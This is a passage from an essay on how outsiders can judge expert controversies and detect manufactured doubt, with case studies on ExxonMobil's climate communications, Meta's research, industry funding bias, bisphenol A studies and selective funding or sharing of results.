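Weinel does not claim that a layperson can use his criteria to decide whom to believe in a genuine controversy. Goldman (2001) addresses that harder problem in *Experts* and lists five sources of evidence a layperson can use.

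| Source of evidence | What a layperson might learn | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | One expert rebuts every point and the other cannot reply | A well-coached speaker can seem better informed |
| Agreement from other experts | Many specialists have reached the same view | They may all be following the same few leaders |
| Ratings and credentials | People who know the field think the expert competent | The people giving the ratings may share the expert's mistakes |
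| Interests and biases | Only one of the experts gains from a particular answer | A whole field may share a bias, such as overstating results to win funding |
| Track record | The expert's earlier claims proved right | A layperson can seldom find the record |

Goldman thought track records might be the best of the five sources of evidence. Few people today can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether the astronomers were right. After enough correct predictions, a layperson can trust the astronomers without understanding their methods. Track records work less well for slow or unprecedented harms, because the outcome comes too late to help with the decision.

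His treatment of agreement is the most useful here, since people so often settle arguments by counting experts. He uses a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is under one explanation than under another. Suppose expert X would accept a true hypothesis 80 percent of the time and a false one 20 percent of the time. X's acceptance then favours the hypothesis by 4 to 1. If a second expert, Y, also accepts it, the 4 has to be multiplied by:

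(chance that Y agrees with X when the hypothesis is true) ÷ (chance that Y agrees with X when it is false)

If Y is as reliable as X and judges independently, the fraction for Y is also 4, and together their judgments favour the hypothesis by 16 to 1. If Y accepts whatever X accepts, both chances are 100 percent, the fraction is 1, and Y's agreement adds nothing. The same is true if Y agrees with X only 40 percent of the time, as long as that figure is the same whether X is right or wrong. Y's agreement counts only to the extent that Y might have caught a mistake by X, for example by running a separate experiment or checking X's reasoning. Agreement among three laboratories with their own data can therefore be better evidence than a petition with a thousand signatures.

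Goldman called his own conclusion mixed, "a cause for neither elation nor gloom". *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is less hopeful and argues for giving up on the problem he set. The Parliament of Australia's *Expertise and public policy*, a guide to strategies for judging experts, takes the more practical view that all of them have faults but are more reliable in combination.

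### Reviews, assessment reports and surveys

Few outsiders can interview a whole field, so most will rely on somebody else's summary of it.

Weinel suggests that one way to check for a live argument is a systematic review, in which researchers collect the studies on a question according to stated rules and weigh them together. This would not have worked for Weber, because his critics had answered him in speech. The result also depends on which question the reviewers ask and which studies they admit. *Genuine versus bogus scientific controversies* (Martini and Andreoletti, 2021) proposes six criteria of its own and applies them to the dispute over statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. It cites a 1989 article declaring the cholesterol controversy over and a 2016 systematic review that found no link, or an inverse one, between LDL cholesterol and death in the elderly. Whether cholesterol predicts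 death in old age is a different question from whether statins prevent heart disease, so someone who had read only the 2016 review might wrongly conclude that statins are useless.

An academy or public body appoints a panel to write an assessment report, which judges the evidence as a whole. The best panels grade their confidence, as the US National Academy of Sciences panel on past climates did for different centuries. Harry Collins, quoted by Caudill, likewise writes of "grades of consensus". Readers of the report usually can't see what the members disagreed about, or whether they softened a sentence so that everyone could sign. Who chose the panel also matters. Caudill describes how a new Australian government in 2013 abolished one climate advisory body and appointed people who favoured inaction to another.

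Surveys measure agreement most directly, but somebody has to decide who counts as an expert. In January 2015 the Pew Research Center compared the views of the public and of scientists on 13 controversies. *Scientific Controversies as Proxy Politics*, in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that the scientists were members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, a general society, so many of them must have been answering outside their own specialties. The wording of the questions matters too. Fileva warns in *What Do Experts Know?* that expert opinions often contain elements from outside the expert's field, especially values. A toxicologist who calls a chemical "safe" is partly expressing a view about how much risk people should accept. Percentages also don't show how independently the respondents reached their answers.

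Counting published papers is the crudest method. In 1992 it would have favoured Weber by two to one.

### Splitting the question

"Is AZT dangerous?" sounds like one question, but the South African dispute contained at least four.

| Question | State in late 1999 |
|---|---|
| Can AZT have toxic effects? | Settled: yes |
| Does it reduce transmission of HIV from mother to child? | Settled: yes, after a 1994 trial and several later ones |
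| Do the risks outweigh the benefits for this use? | Settled: no, with almost no published dissent |
| Should the government pay for it or spend the money on something else? | A political choice |

In late 1998 the government shelved its plans for AZT because of the cost, saying the money would be better spent on education. People could dispute that priority, but the government had not misrepresented the science. A year later Mbeki cited the drug's toxicity, which was real, and treated whether the drug was too dangerous to provide as an open scientific question. Weinel objects that Mbeki's argument took a political decision out of politics, because the country now seemed to be waiting for scientists to finish an investigation.

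The LIGO dispute divides in the same way. In 1992 nobody knew whether the laser detectors would succeed, and it was up to Congress to decide whether the attempt was worth the money. The only settled question was how sensitive Weber's bars were. A critic could have argued honestly against the project from its cost and risk of failure, without mentioning the bars.

A reader can split a question by rewriting the claim as several narrower ones and replacing words such as "safe" and "proven" with something a study could measure, for a stated group of people at a stated level of exposure. The reader can then set aside the parts that depend on values, check each of the others separately, and see which part the public argument relies on. If a speaker's case depends on treating a settled part as open, the doubt is excessive even if other parts are uncertain. If it depends only on a part that experts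 still dispute, the doubt is worth considering, even when it comes from a company with money at stake.

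## Comparing what the same speaker says to different audiences

An outsider who knows which parts of a question are still open can then check whether a company or advocate describes them the same way in every venue. A statement's venue is its setting and audience, such as a journal, an internal memo, an advertisement or testimony. If a company's scientists treat a point as established in journals while the company calls the same point unknown in its advertisements, at least one audience is being misinformed.

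The most detailed comparison of this kind concerns ExxonMobil. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, Supran and Oreskes (2017) compared the company's advertisements with its scientific papers and internal memos. They expanded the comparison in *Addendum to ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’* (2020). Geoffrey Supran was then a researcher at Harvard, and Naomi Oreskes had co-written *Merchants of Doubt*.

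### How the ExxonMobil study worked

In 2015 journalists published internal Exxon documents about climate change. ExxonMobil accused the journalists of cherry-picking, posted some of the documents itself along with a list of its scientists' publications, and invited people to read everything and make up their own minds. In response, Supran and Oreskes collected 187 documents of four kinds: internal documents, peer-reviewed papers, publications without peer review (such as conference papers, speeches and pamphlets), and "advertorials" (paid advertisements in the style of an editorial) that had appeared on the opinion page of The New York Times.

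They marked each passage that acknowledged that global warming is real and human-caused, and each passage that doubted it. Implicit acknowledgement counted too, as in a paper on storing carbon dioxide in the ocean to limit climate change, which took the human cause for granted. They then used these marks to classify each document's overall position as acknowledgement, doubt, a mixture or no position.

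One of the two coded every document. As a check, both separately coded 36 randomly chosen documents, and they agreed on 93 percent of the codes for passages and 89 percent of the overall positions. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was about 0.85 in both cases. This is good evidence that two people could apply the rules consistently, but weaker evidence that the rules were fair, since both coders wrote the study and could usually have told an advertisement from a journal article. However, Supran and Oreskes noted in 2020 that ExxonMobil had not disputed their coding of any document.

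### Allowing for doubt that was reasonable at the time

Exxon wrote in a 1982 internal briefing that there was "no unambiguous scientific evidence that the earth is warming". That was a fair description in 1982, though it would have been badly misleading in a 2002 advertisement. The briefing also included a best estimate that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 1.3 to 3.1 °C.

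Supran and Oreskes used two cutoff dates to avoid penalising doubt of this sort. They treated doubt that the warming was real as reasonable through 1990, and doubt that humans were causing it as reasonable through 1995, the years when the IPCC first concluded that each was true. They considered these cutoffs generous to the company, because IPCC reports summarise finished research and many scientists had reached the same conclusions earlier.

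Without a filter like this, a reader comparing statements made over several years will blame people for not knowing things that nobody knew at the time. The reader can usually use the first major assessment report that stated the conclusion as the cutoff, and excuse doubts expressed before it was published.

The 1995 cutoff is more debatable than Supran and Oreskes suggest. That year the IPCC reported only a "discernible human influence" on climate. It did not conclude until 2001 that most of the warming of the previous 50 years was due to human activities. In between, an honest person could accept that humans had some influence and still doubt that it was large. Moving the second cutoff to 2001 would excuse some of the advertisements from the late 1990s, but not a 2004 advertisement in which ExxonMobil wrote that uncertainties still limited "objective, quantitative determinations regarding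 the human role in recent climate change".

### What the comparison found

| Class of document | Number | Took a position on human-caused warming | Share of those that acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed papers | 72 | 47 | 83% |
| Internal documents | 32 | 20 | 80% |
| Publications without peer review | 47 | 35 | 66% |
| Advertorials | 36 | 26 | 12% |

Of the 26 advertorials that took a position, 21 (81 percent) expressed doubt.

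The figure for internal documents depends heavily on the date filters. Without them, only 17 percent acknowledged human-caused warming outright, while 61 percent mixed acknowledgement with doubt and 22 percent expressed only doubt. The typical memo treated warming as likely and listed the uncertainties, while the typical advertisement gave only the uncertainties. All but two of the memos came before the 1990 IPCC report, and nine of the advertisements expressing doubt ran in 1997. The memos can show what Exxon had learned by the 1980s, but they are poor evidence of what its staff were saying when the advertisements appeared.

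The peer-reviewed papers are a better match in time, and the gap remains when the comparison covers only the years that the classes share. But nearly all of these papers were about research methods or ways of limiting climate change, so much of the acknowledgement was probably implicit. One company scientist, Haroon Kheshgi, co-wrote 52 of the 72. The 83 percent therefore largely reflects what he and his co-authors took for granted.

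Even so, Supran and Oreskes estimated from citation counts that each paper had tens to hundreds of readers, while the advertisements could reach millions. ExxonMobil could truthfully say that it had published its climate research, and most people would still have heard only the doubt. When the company defended itself against the charge of hiding research, Supran and Oreskes called that defense a straw man in *Yes, ExxonMobil misled the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2017), because their study had concluded that the company contributed to climate science and did not suppress it.

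### ExxonMobil's objections

ExxonMobil responded to the 2017 study by calling it "inaccurate and preposterous" and the work of activists. The company maintained that its statements had been consistent with its understanding of climate science. In 2020 its vice president for research and development, Vijay Swarup, published more specific criticisms in the journal that had carried the study. Inside Climate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research* describes the two main ones. (The outlet has a part in the dispute, as it was among the first to publish the internal documents.)

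Swarup first objected that Supran and Oreskes had looked at only a tiny share of the advertisements Mobil placed in The New York Times, and had taken them from a collection compiled by Greenpeace, which campaigns against the company. In *Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’*, Supran and Oreskes (2020) answered that most of the advertisements dealt with other subjects and that at most 4 percent took any position on human-caused warming.

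They also searched the newspaper's archive themselves, which brought the collection to 1,448 advertisements from 1924 to 2013. Of these, 61 took a position on whether warming was real and human-caused. For 1989 to 2004, the period of the original study, the share expressing doubt was 72 percent in the larger sample, compared with 81 percent in the first, and the share acknowledging human-caused warming was 21 percent, compared with 12. The first sample had evidently exaggerated the contrast a little, so Swarup had a point, but the larger sample supports the same conclusion. From 2005 on, most of the advertisements acknowledged human-caused warming, though nearly always implicitly, for example by discussing energy efficiency.

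Swarup's second objection was stronger. Exxon and Mobil were separate companies until they merged in 1999, and the study compared Mobil's advertisements from before the merger with documents that came mostly from Exxon. If one company doubts what another accepts, neither has contradicted itself. Supran and Oreskes replied that the merged company inherited responsibility for both. That may be right about liability, but it doesn't show that either company told different audiences different things.

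Their new evidence is a better answer. From 2000 to 2004, after the merger, 12 of the 16 advertisements that took a position expressed doubt, while the merged company's scientists were publishing papers that mostly acknowledged human-caused warming. In 1995, before the merger, Mobil also helped write a primer on climate science for the Global Climate Coalition, an industry group. According to the primer, contrarian theories "do not offer convincing arguments" against the standard account of warming caused by greenhouse gases. Two years later, Mobil wrote in an advertisement that "we still don't know what role man-made greenhouse gases might play". This is probably the best single comparison in the dispute, because the company and the topic are the same and the dates are close.

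Swarup also cited Kimberly Neuendorf's critical review of the study. ExxonMobil had paid for the review by Neuendorf, who was at Cleveland State University. Swarup's comment did not disclose the payment, although Neuendorf's paper did, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *New Study Undermines Accusation ExxonMobil Tried to Mislead Public on Climate Change*. Supran and Oreskes disclosed a grant from the Rockefeller Family Fund. Neither the funding nor its disclosure affects the calculations for the larger sample.

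### How good Exxon's own projections were

In testimony to the Senate Budget Committee, Supran described a 2023 study he wrote with Oreskes and the climate scientist Stefan Rahmstorf. They gathered every available projection of global warming that Exxon and ExxonMobil scientists reported between 1977 and 2003. The projected warming was 0.20 °C per decade, give or take 0.04. They tested the projections statistically, and Supran told the senators that the company's scientists had predicted global warming with "shocking skill and accuracy".

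Supran concluded that Exxon "knew" how fast the planet would warm, but an accurate forecast isn't enough to show that. People can make a good forecast and still be unsure of it, as Exxon's scientists plainly were around 1980. Comparing what Exxon told different audiences requires knowing how confident the company was at the time, which can't be inferred from a forecast's later success.

The projections are more useful for checking ExxonMobil's claim, in a 2000 advertisement, that climate models were "not yet capable of predicting Earth's global climate". By then the earliest projections by its own scientists were about twenty years old, and anyone at the company could have compared them with the temperature record. The advertisement would have been a fair report of the company's experience if it had made that comparison and found that the models failed, but the 2023 study makes this hard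 to believe.

### Meta's research and its defence in court

Forty-seven states similarly accused Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, of deliberately designing features that addict children and hiding this from the public. Their lawsuit followed newspaper reports, beginning in 2021, that the company knew Instagram could harm teenagers' mental health and body image, especially among girls. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle the states' claims (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*).

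In 2020 Meta studied what happened when people stopped using Facebook for a week. School districts suing Meta in the same federal court described the study in a filing that became public in November 2025. According to the filing, participants reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and Meta ended the project without publishing the results. The school districts contrasted this with Meta's statement to Congress that it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. Meta responded that it had stopped the study because the method was flawed.

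The two statements don't flatly contradict each other. A study of Facebook users in general does not measure harm to teenage girls, so Meta could have had those results and still been unable to give Congress a figure. Its explanation for ending the project may also be true. It would help to know whether Meta has ever dropped a similarly flawed study whose results favoured the company. The school districts chose which documents to quote, and they had no reason to look for evidence of such a study.

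At the states' trial in Oakland, Instagram head Adam Mosseri defended Meta's record on child safety. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, testified that the company had consistently put profits before safety. The settlement ended the trial before the jury reached a verdict.

In a separate case, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harming the mental health of a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. A judge refused to overturn the $6 million award, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Meta has appealed. It disputes the finding that it designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

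Internal research that finds harm is not enough to refute that defence, because a company that cares about its users would also study how its products affect them. The company's later actions are more informative. Meta has since introduced separate accounts for teenagers, with stronger protections on messaging and privacy. Child safety experts and some former employees call such features window dressing.

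### Comparing venues without internal papers

The evidence about Meta came out through leaks and lawsuits, and most people need to form a view before either happens. They can still compare what an organisation publishes for different audiences. In 2004 a reader could have compared ExxonMobil's journal articles with its advertisements without seeing any internal memos, although it would have taken some effort. Supran and Oreskes needed the libraries of two universities and loans from abroad to get all the academic documents.

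1. Pick one narrow claim that means the same thing in every venue. "Humans caused most of the recent warming" will do, but "climate science is uncertain" is too vague.
2. Collect statements on that claim by the same organisation, made within a year or two of each other. Note who signed each one.
3. Find out when experts settled the claim, and set aside any doubt from before that date.
4. Sort the statements into acknowledgement, doubt, both or neither. It is best to have somebody remove the names and venues first, and to have a second person sort the statements separately.
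5. Compare the venues, including what each one leaves out.

Speakers face different pressures in each venue, so some differences are normal.

| Venue | Main audience | What to allow for |
|---|---|---|
| Journal articles | Specialists | Reviewers can object to false claims, but authors may never address the public question directly |
| Investor filings | Shareholders and regulators | Misleading investors can be illegal, so lawyers often list even remote risks |
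| Testimony | Legislators and courts | Lying can be a crime, so witnesses tend to answer narrowly |
| Advertising | The public | The company controls every word and has little space |

Lobbying papers are worth adding where a government publishes them, including for AI companies that also speak publicly about risk.

A speaker's statements to different audiences often differ in emphasis without contradicting each other, and a reader who looks only for contradictions can miss what they all leave out. In 2010 Rex Tillerson, then ExxonMobil's chief executive, testified to a House subcommittee that there was "no question climate is changing" and that greenhouse gases from industry were one of the contributors. In a 2013 television interview he said there were uncertainties about "what the principal drivers of climate change are". Both statements could be true, because a contributor need not be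 a principal driver. But in 2001 the IPCC had already attributed most of the recent warming to humans, and Tillerson did not concede that in either place.

In *Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil's climate change communications*, Supran and Oreskes (2021) used software to compare the wording of 180 documents. They found that the company had overemphasised some terms in public, such as climate "risk" and consumer "demand" for energy, and avoided others. These differences in wording are weaker evidence than a contradiction, since any company will choose its words differently for customers than for engineers.

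Omissions are even weaker evidence. Twenty-four of the 187 documents touched on the possibility that limits on emissions would leave some fossil fuels unusable, but none of the advertisements did. This possibility would matter a great deal in a report to shareholders, but few companies would raise it in an advertisement.

### Innocent reasons for a mismatch

When a company contradicts itself, different people may have written the two statements. In 2001 Kheshgi, who worked for ExxonMobil, co-wrote the IPCC's summary for policymakers. That same year ExxonMobil gave reporters talking points which stated that the IPCC's "members are not scientists". Whoever wrote the talking points may never have spoken to Kheshgi, so possibly neither was dishonest. But the company employed them both and issued the talking points under its name, so an outsider can ask it which view it holds. By 1988 or 1989,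 Exxon's internal communications plan on the greenhouse effect included an aim to "emphasize the uncertainty", which makes it less likely that the contradiction was an accident.

Writers also simplify for the public, usually by cutting qualifications, so a popular version tends to sound more certain than the research behind it. This could explain why a press release overstates a danger, but it can't easily explain why ExxonMobil's advertisements dwelt on uncertainty more than the company's papers did. The direction of a mismatch therefore matters. Public statements can also be more alarming than the research, as when Andrew Wakefield made stronger claims against the MMR vaccine in public than in his paper.

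Lawyers may have advised caution, since a plaintiff can quote an admission in court. That could plausibly explain silence, or the vague references to "risk" in ExxonMobil's later advertisements, but it does not explain well why the company paid to publish doubts that nobody had asked it to express. Each advertorial cost roughly $31,000 in 2016 dollars, and for years Mobil ran one every Thursday, though most were about other subjects.

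Internal documents can mislead too. People speculate more freely in private, partly because they expect colleagues to recognise speculation. In a 1980 memo, someone at Exxon wrote that if the Antarctic ice sheet melted, the sea could rise by about five metres and flood Florida. This was a possibility, not a prediction, so Exxon was not concealing a finding by leaving it out of its advertisements.

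A single mismatch may have any of these causes, but several mismatches that all favour the speaker's interests are harder to excuse, especially if outsiders have pointed them out. In 2000 ExxonMobil ran an advertisement titled "Unsettled Science" with a graph of past sea temperatures in the Sargasso Sea, part of the North Atlantic. Lloyd Keigwin, the scientist whose data it used, called this "very misleading" because one patch of ocean cannot represent the whole planet.

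A speaker who tells every audience the same thing may still be exaggerating the doubt. Someone who sincerely believes a mistaken view, as Clarence Cook Little probably did about cigarettes, will tend to repeat it everywhere. A well-organised campaign can also get its scientists, lawyers and advertisers to use the same wording. Consistency is therefore only weak evidence of sincere uncertainty, but a clear contradiction on the same narrow claim, at about the same time, is fairly strong evidence that somebody is exaggerating the doubt.

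## Tracing funding and what it did to the research

A company that tells every audience the same thing may still have paid for the research it cites. A funding tie is money, employment or ownership that links a speaker to a party with something to gain or lose from the conclusion. Many journals require authors to declare their ties, which makes funding one of the easier indicators to check. The evidence doesn't support treating a tie as decisive, though people tend to do so. Several teams have measured how much sponsored research differs from other research, and the difference varies a great deal between fields.

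### How much a funding tie tells

The broadest measurement comes from Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), in which Lundh and colleagues reviewed 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies reported favourable results 1.27 times as often (with a margin of error from 1.17 to 1.37) and reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often.

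If 100 out of 200 independent studies favour a product, about 127 out of 200 comparable sponsored studies would favour it. Roughly 100 of those 127 would have come out the same way whoever sponsored them, so sponsorship accounts for the other 27, or about a fifth. Even that may be too high, because a company that pays for a large trial has usually picked a drug that did well in smaller ones. A reader who dismissed all 127 would discard mostly good evidence.

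Figures on industry funding can look much worse without a comparison group. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues (2023) looked at 600 trials and found that 68 percent had industry funding. Of the industry-funded trials, 89 percent favoured the sponsor's product. But doctors probably cite trials of treatments that work more than trials of treatments that don't, so one would expect a high success rate among the most cited trials.

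Lundh and colleagues also compared the quality of the studies' methods and found no difference between sponsored and other studies on most standard checks, such as whether researchers assigned patients to treatments properly. Sponsored studies did better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who gets which treatment. So a reader can't rule out bias in a sponsored study with the usual checklist. Reading the results before the conclusions is more useful, since the two agreed less often in sponsored studies.

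The gap is far larger elsewhere. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on passive smoking. After they allowed for each article's quality, topic, year and whether it was peer reviewed, only a tie to the tobacco industry predicted whether it would call passive smoking harmless. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* (Fugh-Berman, 2013) describes a similar split in laboratory research on whether a class of anaemia drugs given to cancer patients could set off cell signals that help tumours grow. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship, and Author* (Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero, 2016) compared reviews of whether artificially sweetened drinks affect weight.

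| Research | Outcome that suits the industry | With industry tie | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews of passive smoking | Authors conclude it is not harmful | 29 of 31 | 10 of 75 |
| Laboratory studies of anaemia drugs | No tumour-promoting signals | 10 of 10 | 2 of 34 |
| Reviews of sweetened drinks | Results favour sweeteners | 3 of 4 | 1 of 23 |

The sweetener figures give a ratio of 17.25, but the margin of error runs from 2.34 to 127.29, and one more favourable review among the 23 would have halved the ratio. The direction is probably right, but the size is close to a guess. The same paper reports a ratio of 7.36 for authors with financial ties to the food industry, which looks wrong because the counts beside it (18 of 22 favourable conclusions, against 4 of 9) work out at about 1.8.

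Competitors that sell sugar or water funded four of the sweetener reviews, and all four reached conclusions unfavourable to sweeteners. Mandrioli and colleagues counted "the evidence is inconclusive" as a favourable conclusion, since it gives nobody a reason to stop drinking diet soda. By that rule, 15 of the 23 reviews without industry sponsors reached favourable conclusions, though only one had favourable results. Anyone who treated "inconclusive" as a sign of manufactured doubt would have accused many independent reviewers.

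### When independent studies found more

In *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*, Krauth, Anglemyer and colleagues (2014) examined whether company money inflates the results of animal studies. They collected 63 studies of whether statins, which lower cholesterol, protect animals' arteries. Contrary to that concern, the average benefit was larger in studies without industry money (1.99 standard deviations) than in wholly industry-funded studies (0.73). In studies with mixed funding, it was close to 0.73.

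They suggested that a company gains from caution at this stage, because a drug that looks good in rabbits and then fails in people wastes an expensive trial. Once human trials begin, the company gains from optimism. This explanation is plausible, but it was offered after the results were known, and a theory of bias that can explain a difference in either direction is hard to test. Alternatively, the independent studies may have been the less reliable group. Their results varied much more between studies, as they would if university laboratories were publishing only their most striking findings.

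Favourable conclusions were still more common in industry-funded studies (18 of 19) than in independent ones (21 of 28), though the difference could be due to chance. If the independent studies did exaggerate, a reader who believed them and discounted the companies' results would have overestimated how well the drugs worked.

Bero co-wrote the Cochrane review and the passive-smoking, sweetener and statin papers, so they are not four independent sources of evidence. She did publish the one that went against the pattern, which counts in her favour.

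A funding tie is therefore a reason to read a study closely, but it isn't enough to reject the study. It also doesn't show whether the money came before the researcher's view, since the researcher may already have held that view when the funding arrived. A sponsored finding that hurts the sponsor deserves extra trust, because the company had good reason to prefer a different result.

### Comparing the design with the conclusion

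The philosopher Martin Carrier proposes a test in his chapter of Kourany and Carrier (2020), *Science and the Production of Ignorance*. He compares what a study's design could have detected with what its authors conclude. If the two don't match and the authors don't mention it, he calls it false advertising. The test doesn't depend on anyone's motives, and the published paper usually includes both the design and the conclusion.

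In practice it takes four steps.

1. Write down the conclusion that the authors want readers to draw, for example that a chemical is safe at ordinary doses.
2. Suppose that the conclusion is false, and work out what the researchers would then have seen.
3. Check whether this study could have shown it. Were there enough subjects, did the study last long enough, and could the subjects respond at all?
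4. If it could not, check whether the authors admitted it.

### Bisphenol A and the wrong rat

Carrier's main example is bisphenol A, a chemical in hard plastics and in the resin that lines food cans. Small amounts leach out and people swallow them. The chemical acts like the hormone oestrogen, and since the late 1990s researchers have argued over whether such low doses matter.

Vom Saal and Hughes (2005), in *An extensive new literature concerning low-dose effects of bisphenol A*, counted 115 low-dose experiments published by the end of 2004, of which 94 reported significant effects. A significant effect here is a change that chance is unlikely to explain, such as a heavier prostate in a young mouse, and isn't necessarily harmful. More than 90 percent of the government-funded studies reported such effects, but none of the industry-funded ones did. Vom Saal and Welshons (2006), in *Large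 effects from small exposures*, later counted only 11 industry studies. Frederick vom Saal, who worked on both counts, had also run the experiments that started the dispute, so he had a stake in the result.

The results differ strikingly by funder, but that doesn't show which side was wrong. The strain of rat used is more informative. Many of the studies that found no effect used a common laboratory strain, the CD-SD rat, which according to vom Saal and Welshons hardly responds to oestrogen, even when given as a powerful drug. If bisphenol A did act like oestrogen at low doses, these rats would probably not have shown the effect.

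Researchers can guard against this with a positive control, a group of animals that gets a substance already known to have the effect. If the positive control group responds and the bisphenol A group doesn't, the negative result is evidence against an effect. If neither group responds, the experiment has failed. Some of the industry-funded studies had no positive control, and in a few others the positive control group didn't respond but the researchers reported a negative result anyway. A panel of the US National Toxicology Program advised researchers to base their choice of animals on responsiveness to the kind of chemical under test, "not on convenience and familiarity".

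Carrier grants that insensitive rats have a legitimate use. If even they react to a chemical, it is probably potent, so a study with such rats protects a manufacturer against a false alarm. But the industry's scientists used the rats to reassure the public that there was no danger, which the study design couldn't show.

George Gray and colleagues replied in a 2004 study funded by the American Plastics Council. They pointed out that the industry's rats were a standard strain that anyone could buy. Vom Saal had bred his own animals, which might have become oversensitive, and nobody could check because the strain no longer existed. He had also given them feed that may have contained oestrogen-like substances. Each side was accusing the other of breaking the normal rules of research, so an outsider could not have settled the dispute just by asking who had broken them.

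Carrier thinks his test settles the matter, because doubts about vom Saal's animals don't show that the industry's rats could respond. I find this argument convincing but limited.

but it covers only the negative studies, and a worthless negative result is not evidence of harm.

The studies that reported effects also had weaknesses. *Impact of Bisphenol A and its alternatives on oocyte health*, a review of effects on egg cells, lists eight animal studies that reported harm at low doses and that the US Food and Drug Administration assessed between 2009 and 2013. The agency set seven of them aside for reasons such as unclear reporting, too few doses, or fewer than ten animals or samples per group.

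Government scientists also reported negative results. In 2010 Ryan and colleagues at the US Environmental Protection Agency found no low-dose effects in another strain, the Long-Evans rat. Critics replied in *Flawed Experimental design reveals the* (2010) that these rats, too, were relatively insensitive to the oestrogen in the positive control. If the critics were right, scientists with no industry sponsor had made the same kind of mistake.

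In 2023 the European Food Safety Authority cut its tolerable daily intake for bisphenol A by a factor of 20,000, mainly because of effects on the immune system in mice. Germany's risk assessment institute thought the cut was far too large. The industry's early reassurance looks premature now, but experts still disagree about how much is safe.

### The same test on an alarming study

In 2012 Gilles-Éric Séralini and colleagues reported more cancer in rats given genetically modified maize or the weedkiller Roundup. Séralini had campaigned against genetically modified crops for years. The team used a group size and strain that were normal for a toxicity study, but a cancer study would have needed groups five times as large and rats less prone to tumours. Because the groups were small and these rats often get cancer anyway, chance could have produced the difference.

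The journal retracted the paper, and its editor said there was no evidence of fraud. When the team republished the work in 2014, they focused on poisoning and mentioned cancer only in passing. Carrier counts the original paper as false advertising, like the bisphenol A studies, although this time the error made a product look more dangerous.

His test is hard for outsiders to apply alone, because few of them know which rats respond to oestrogen. They will usually need a critic to point out the problem, and can then check whether the researchers have an answer. The test will also catch honest researchers who got carried away, so it is suitable for judging a claim but not for accusing anyone. It works on one study at a time, so it can miss a body of research that misleads even though every study in it is sound.

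### Choosing whom to fund

Sometimes a sponsor gets an author to change a conclusion. *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* describes how Philip Morris commissioned a review of the causes of sudden infant death. The author first concluded that second-hand smoke was an independent risk factor, but after the company commented, the author changed this to "less well established". The author kept the right of final approval throughout, so a promise of academic freedom in a contract is not much of a safeguard.

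A sponsor usually doesn't need to ask researchers for favorable results, because it can fund those who already hold favorable views. A former drug company executive told Fugh-Berman that it is worthwhile to support "particular researchers whose point of view supports marketing goals". The philosophers Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner showed in 2017 how this selective funding can bias a whole field without corrupting anyone in it.

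Scientists differ in their methods, and some methods happen to produce results a company likes. Suppose that ten laboratories study a drug, five with a method that tends to favor the drug and five with one that doesn't. A company funds the first five, which then publish twice as many papers as the other five. The favorable method now accounts for two thirds of the literature, although no laboratory has changed its results. When researchers retire, universities replace them with people trained in the most productive laboratories, so two thirds of the next generation use that method. If the company keeps paying, the method accounts for 80 percent of that generation's papers and almost 90 percent of the following generation's.

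Holman and Bruner's historical example is a group of drugs for irregular heartbeats. People who had extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, and the drugs suppressed the extra beats. Many researchers sincerely thought this would save lives, and companies supported their work. A government-funded trial then measured deaths instead of extra heartbeats. By its 1991 report, 63 of the 755 patients given either of two of these drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 given a placebo.

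Holman and Bruner warned that independent funding could make the bias worse. If a public agency awards grants based on past publications, it will favour the researchers whom industry money has already made productive.

An outsider can look for selective funding by asking which methods the sponsored researchers share and whether researchers who use other methods get different answers. In the heart case, the revealing question was whether anyone had counted deaths. Checking individual scientists for honesty won't reveal selective funding.

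### Sharing only the convenient results

A company can also mislead with research it had no part in. James Weatherall, Cailin O'Connor and Justin Bruner published a mathematical model of this in 2020. Scientists in the model test whether a new option is better than an old one, and they share all their results honestly. Policymakers do no research and learn from the scientists. A propagandist passes on to the policymakers only the results that, by chance, point the wrong way.

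Small studies are more likely than large ones to produce misleading results by chance. Suppose that a new treatment helps 60 percent of patients and the old one helps 50 percent. In a study of ten patients, the new treatment has about a 17 percent chance of helping fewer than half of them. In a study of 100 patients, the chance is under 2 percent. If scientists test 1,000 patients in groups of ten, about 17 of the 100 studies will make the new treatment look worse. If they test the same patients in groups of 100, most likely none will.

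A propagandist who mails out the 17 small studies tells no lies, and every scientist involved has been honest. Yet in the model, policymakers often settle on the false conclusion while the scientists settle on the true one. Small studies make the propagandist's job much easier. A company with its own research budget can also exploit this by funding many small studies and publishing the ones that suit it.

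Companies can leave out evidence simply by not publishing a trial. Fugh-Berman cites an analysis of 546 registered drug trials. Within two years of finishing, 32 percent of the trials with only industry funding were published, compared with 54 percent of those with government funding. Some of the unpublished trials may only have been late.

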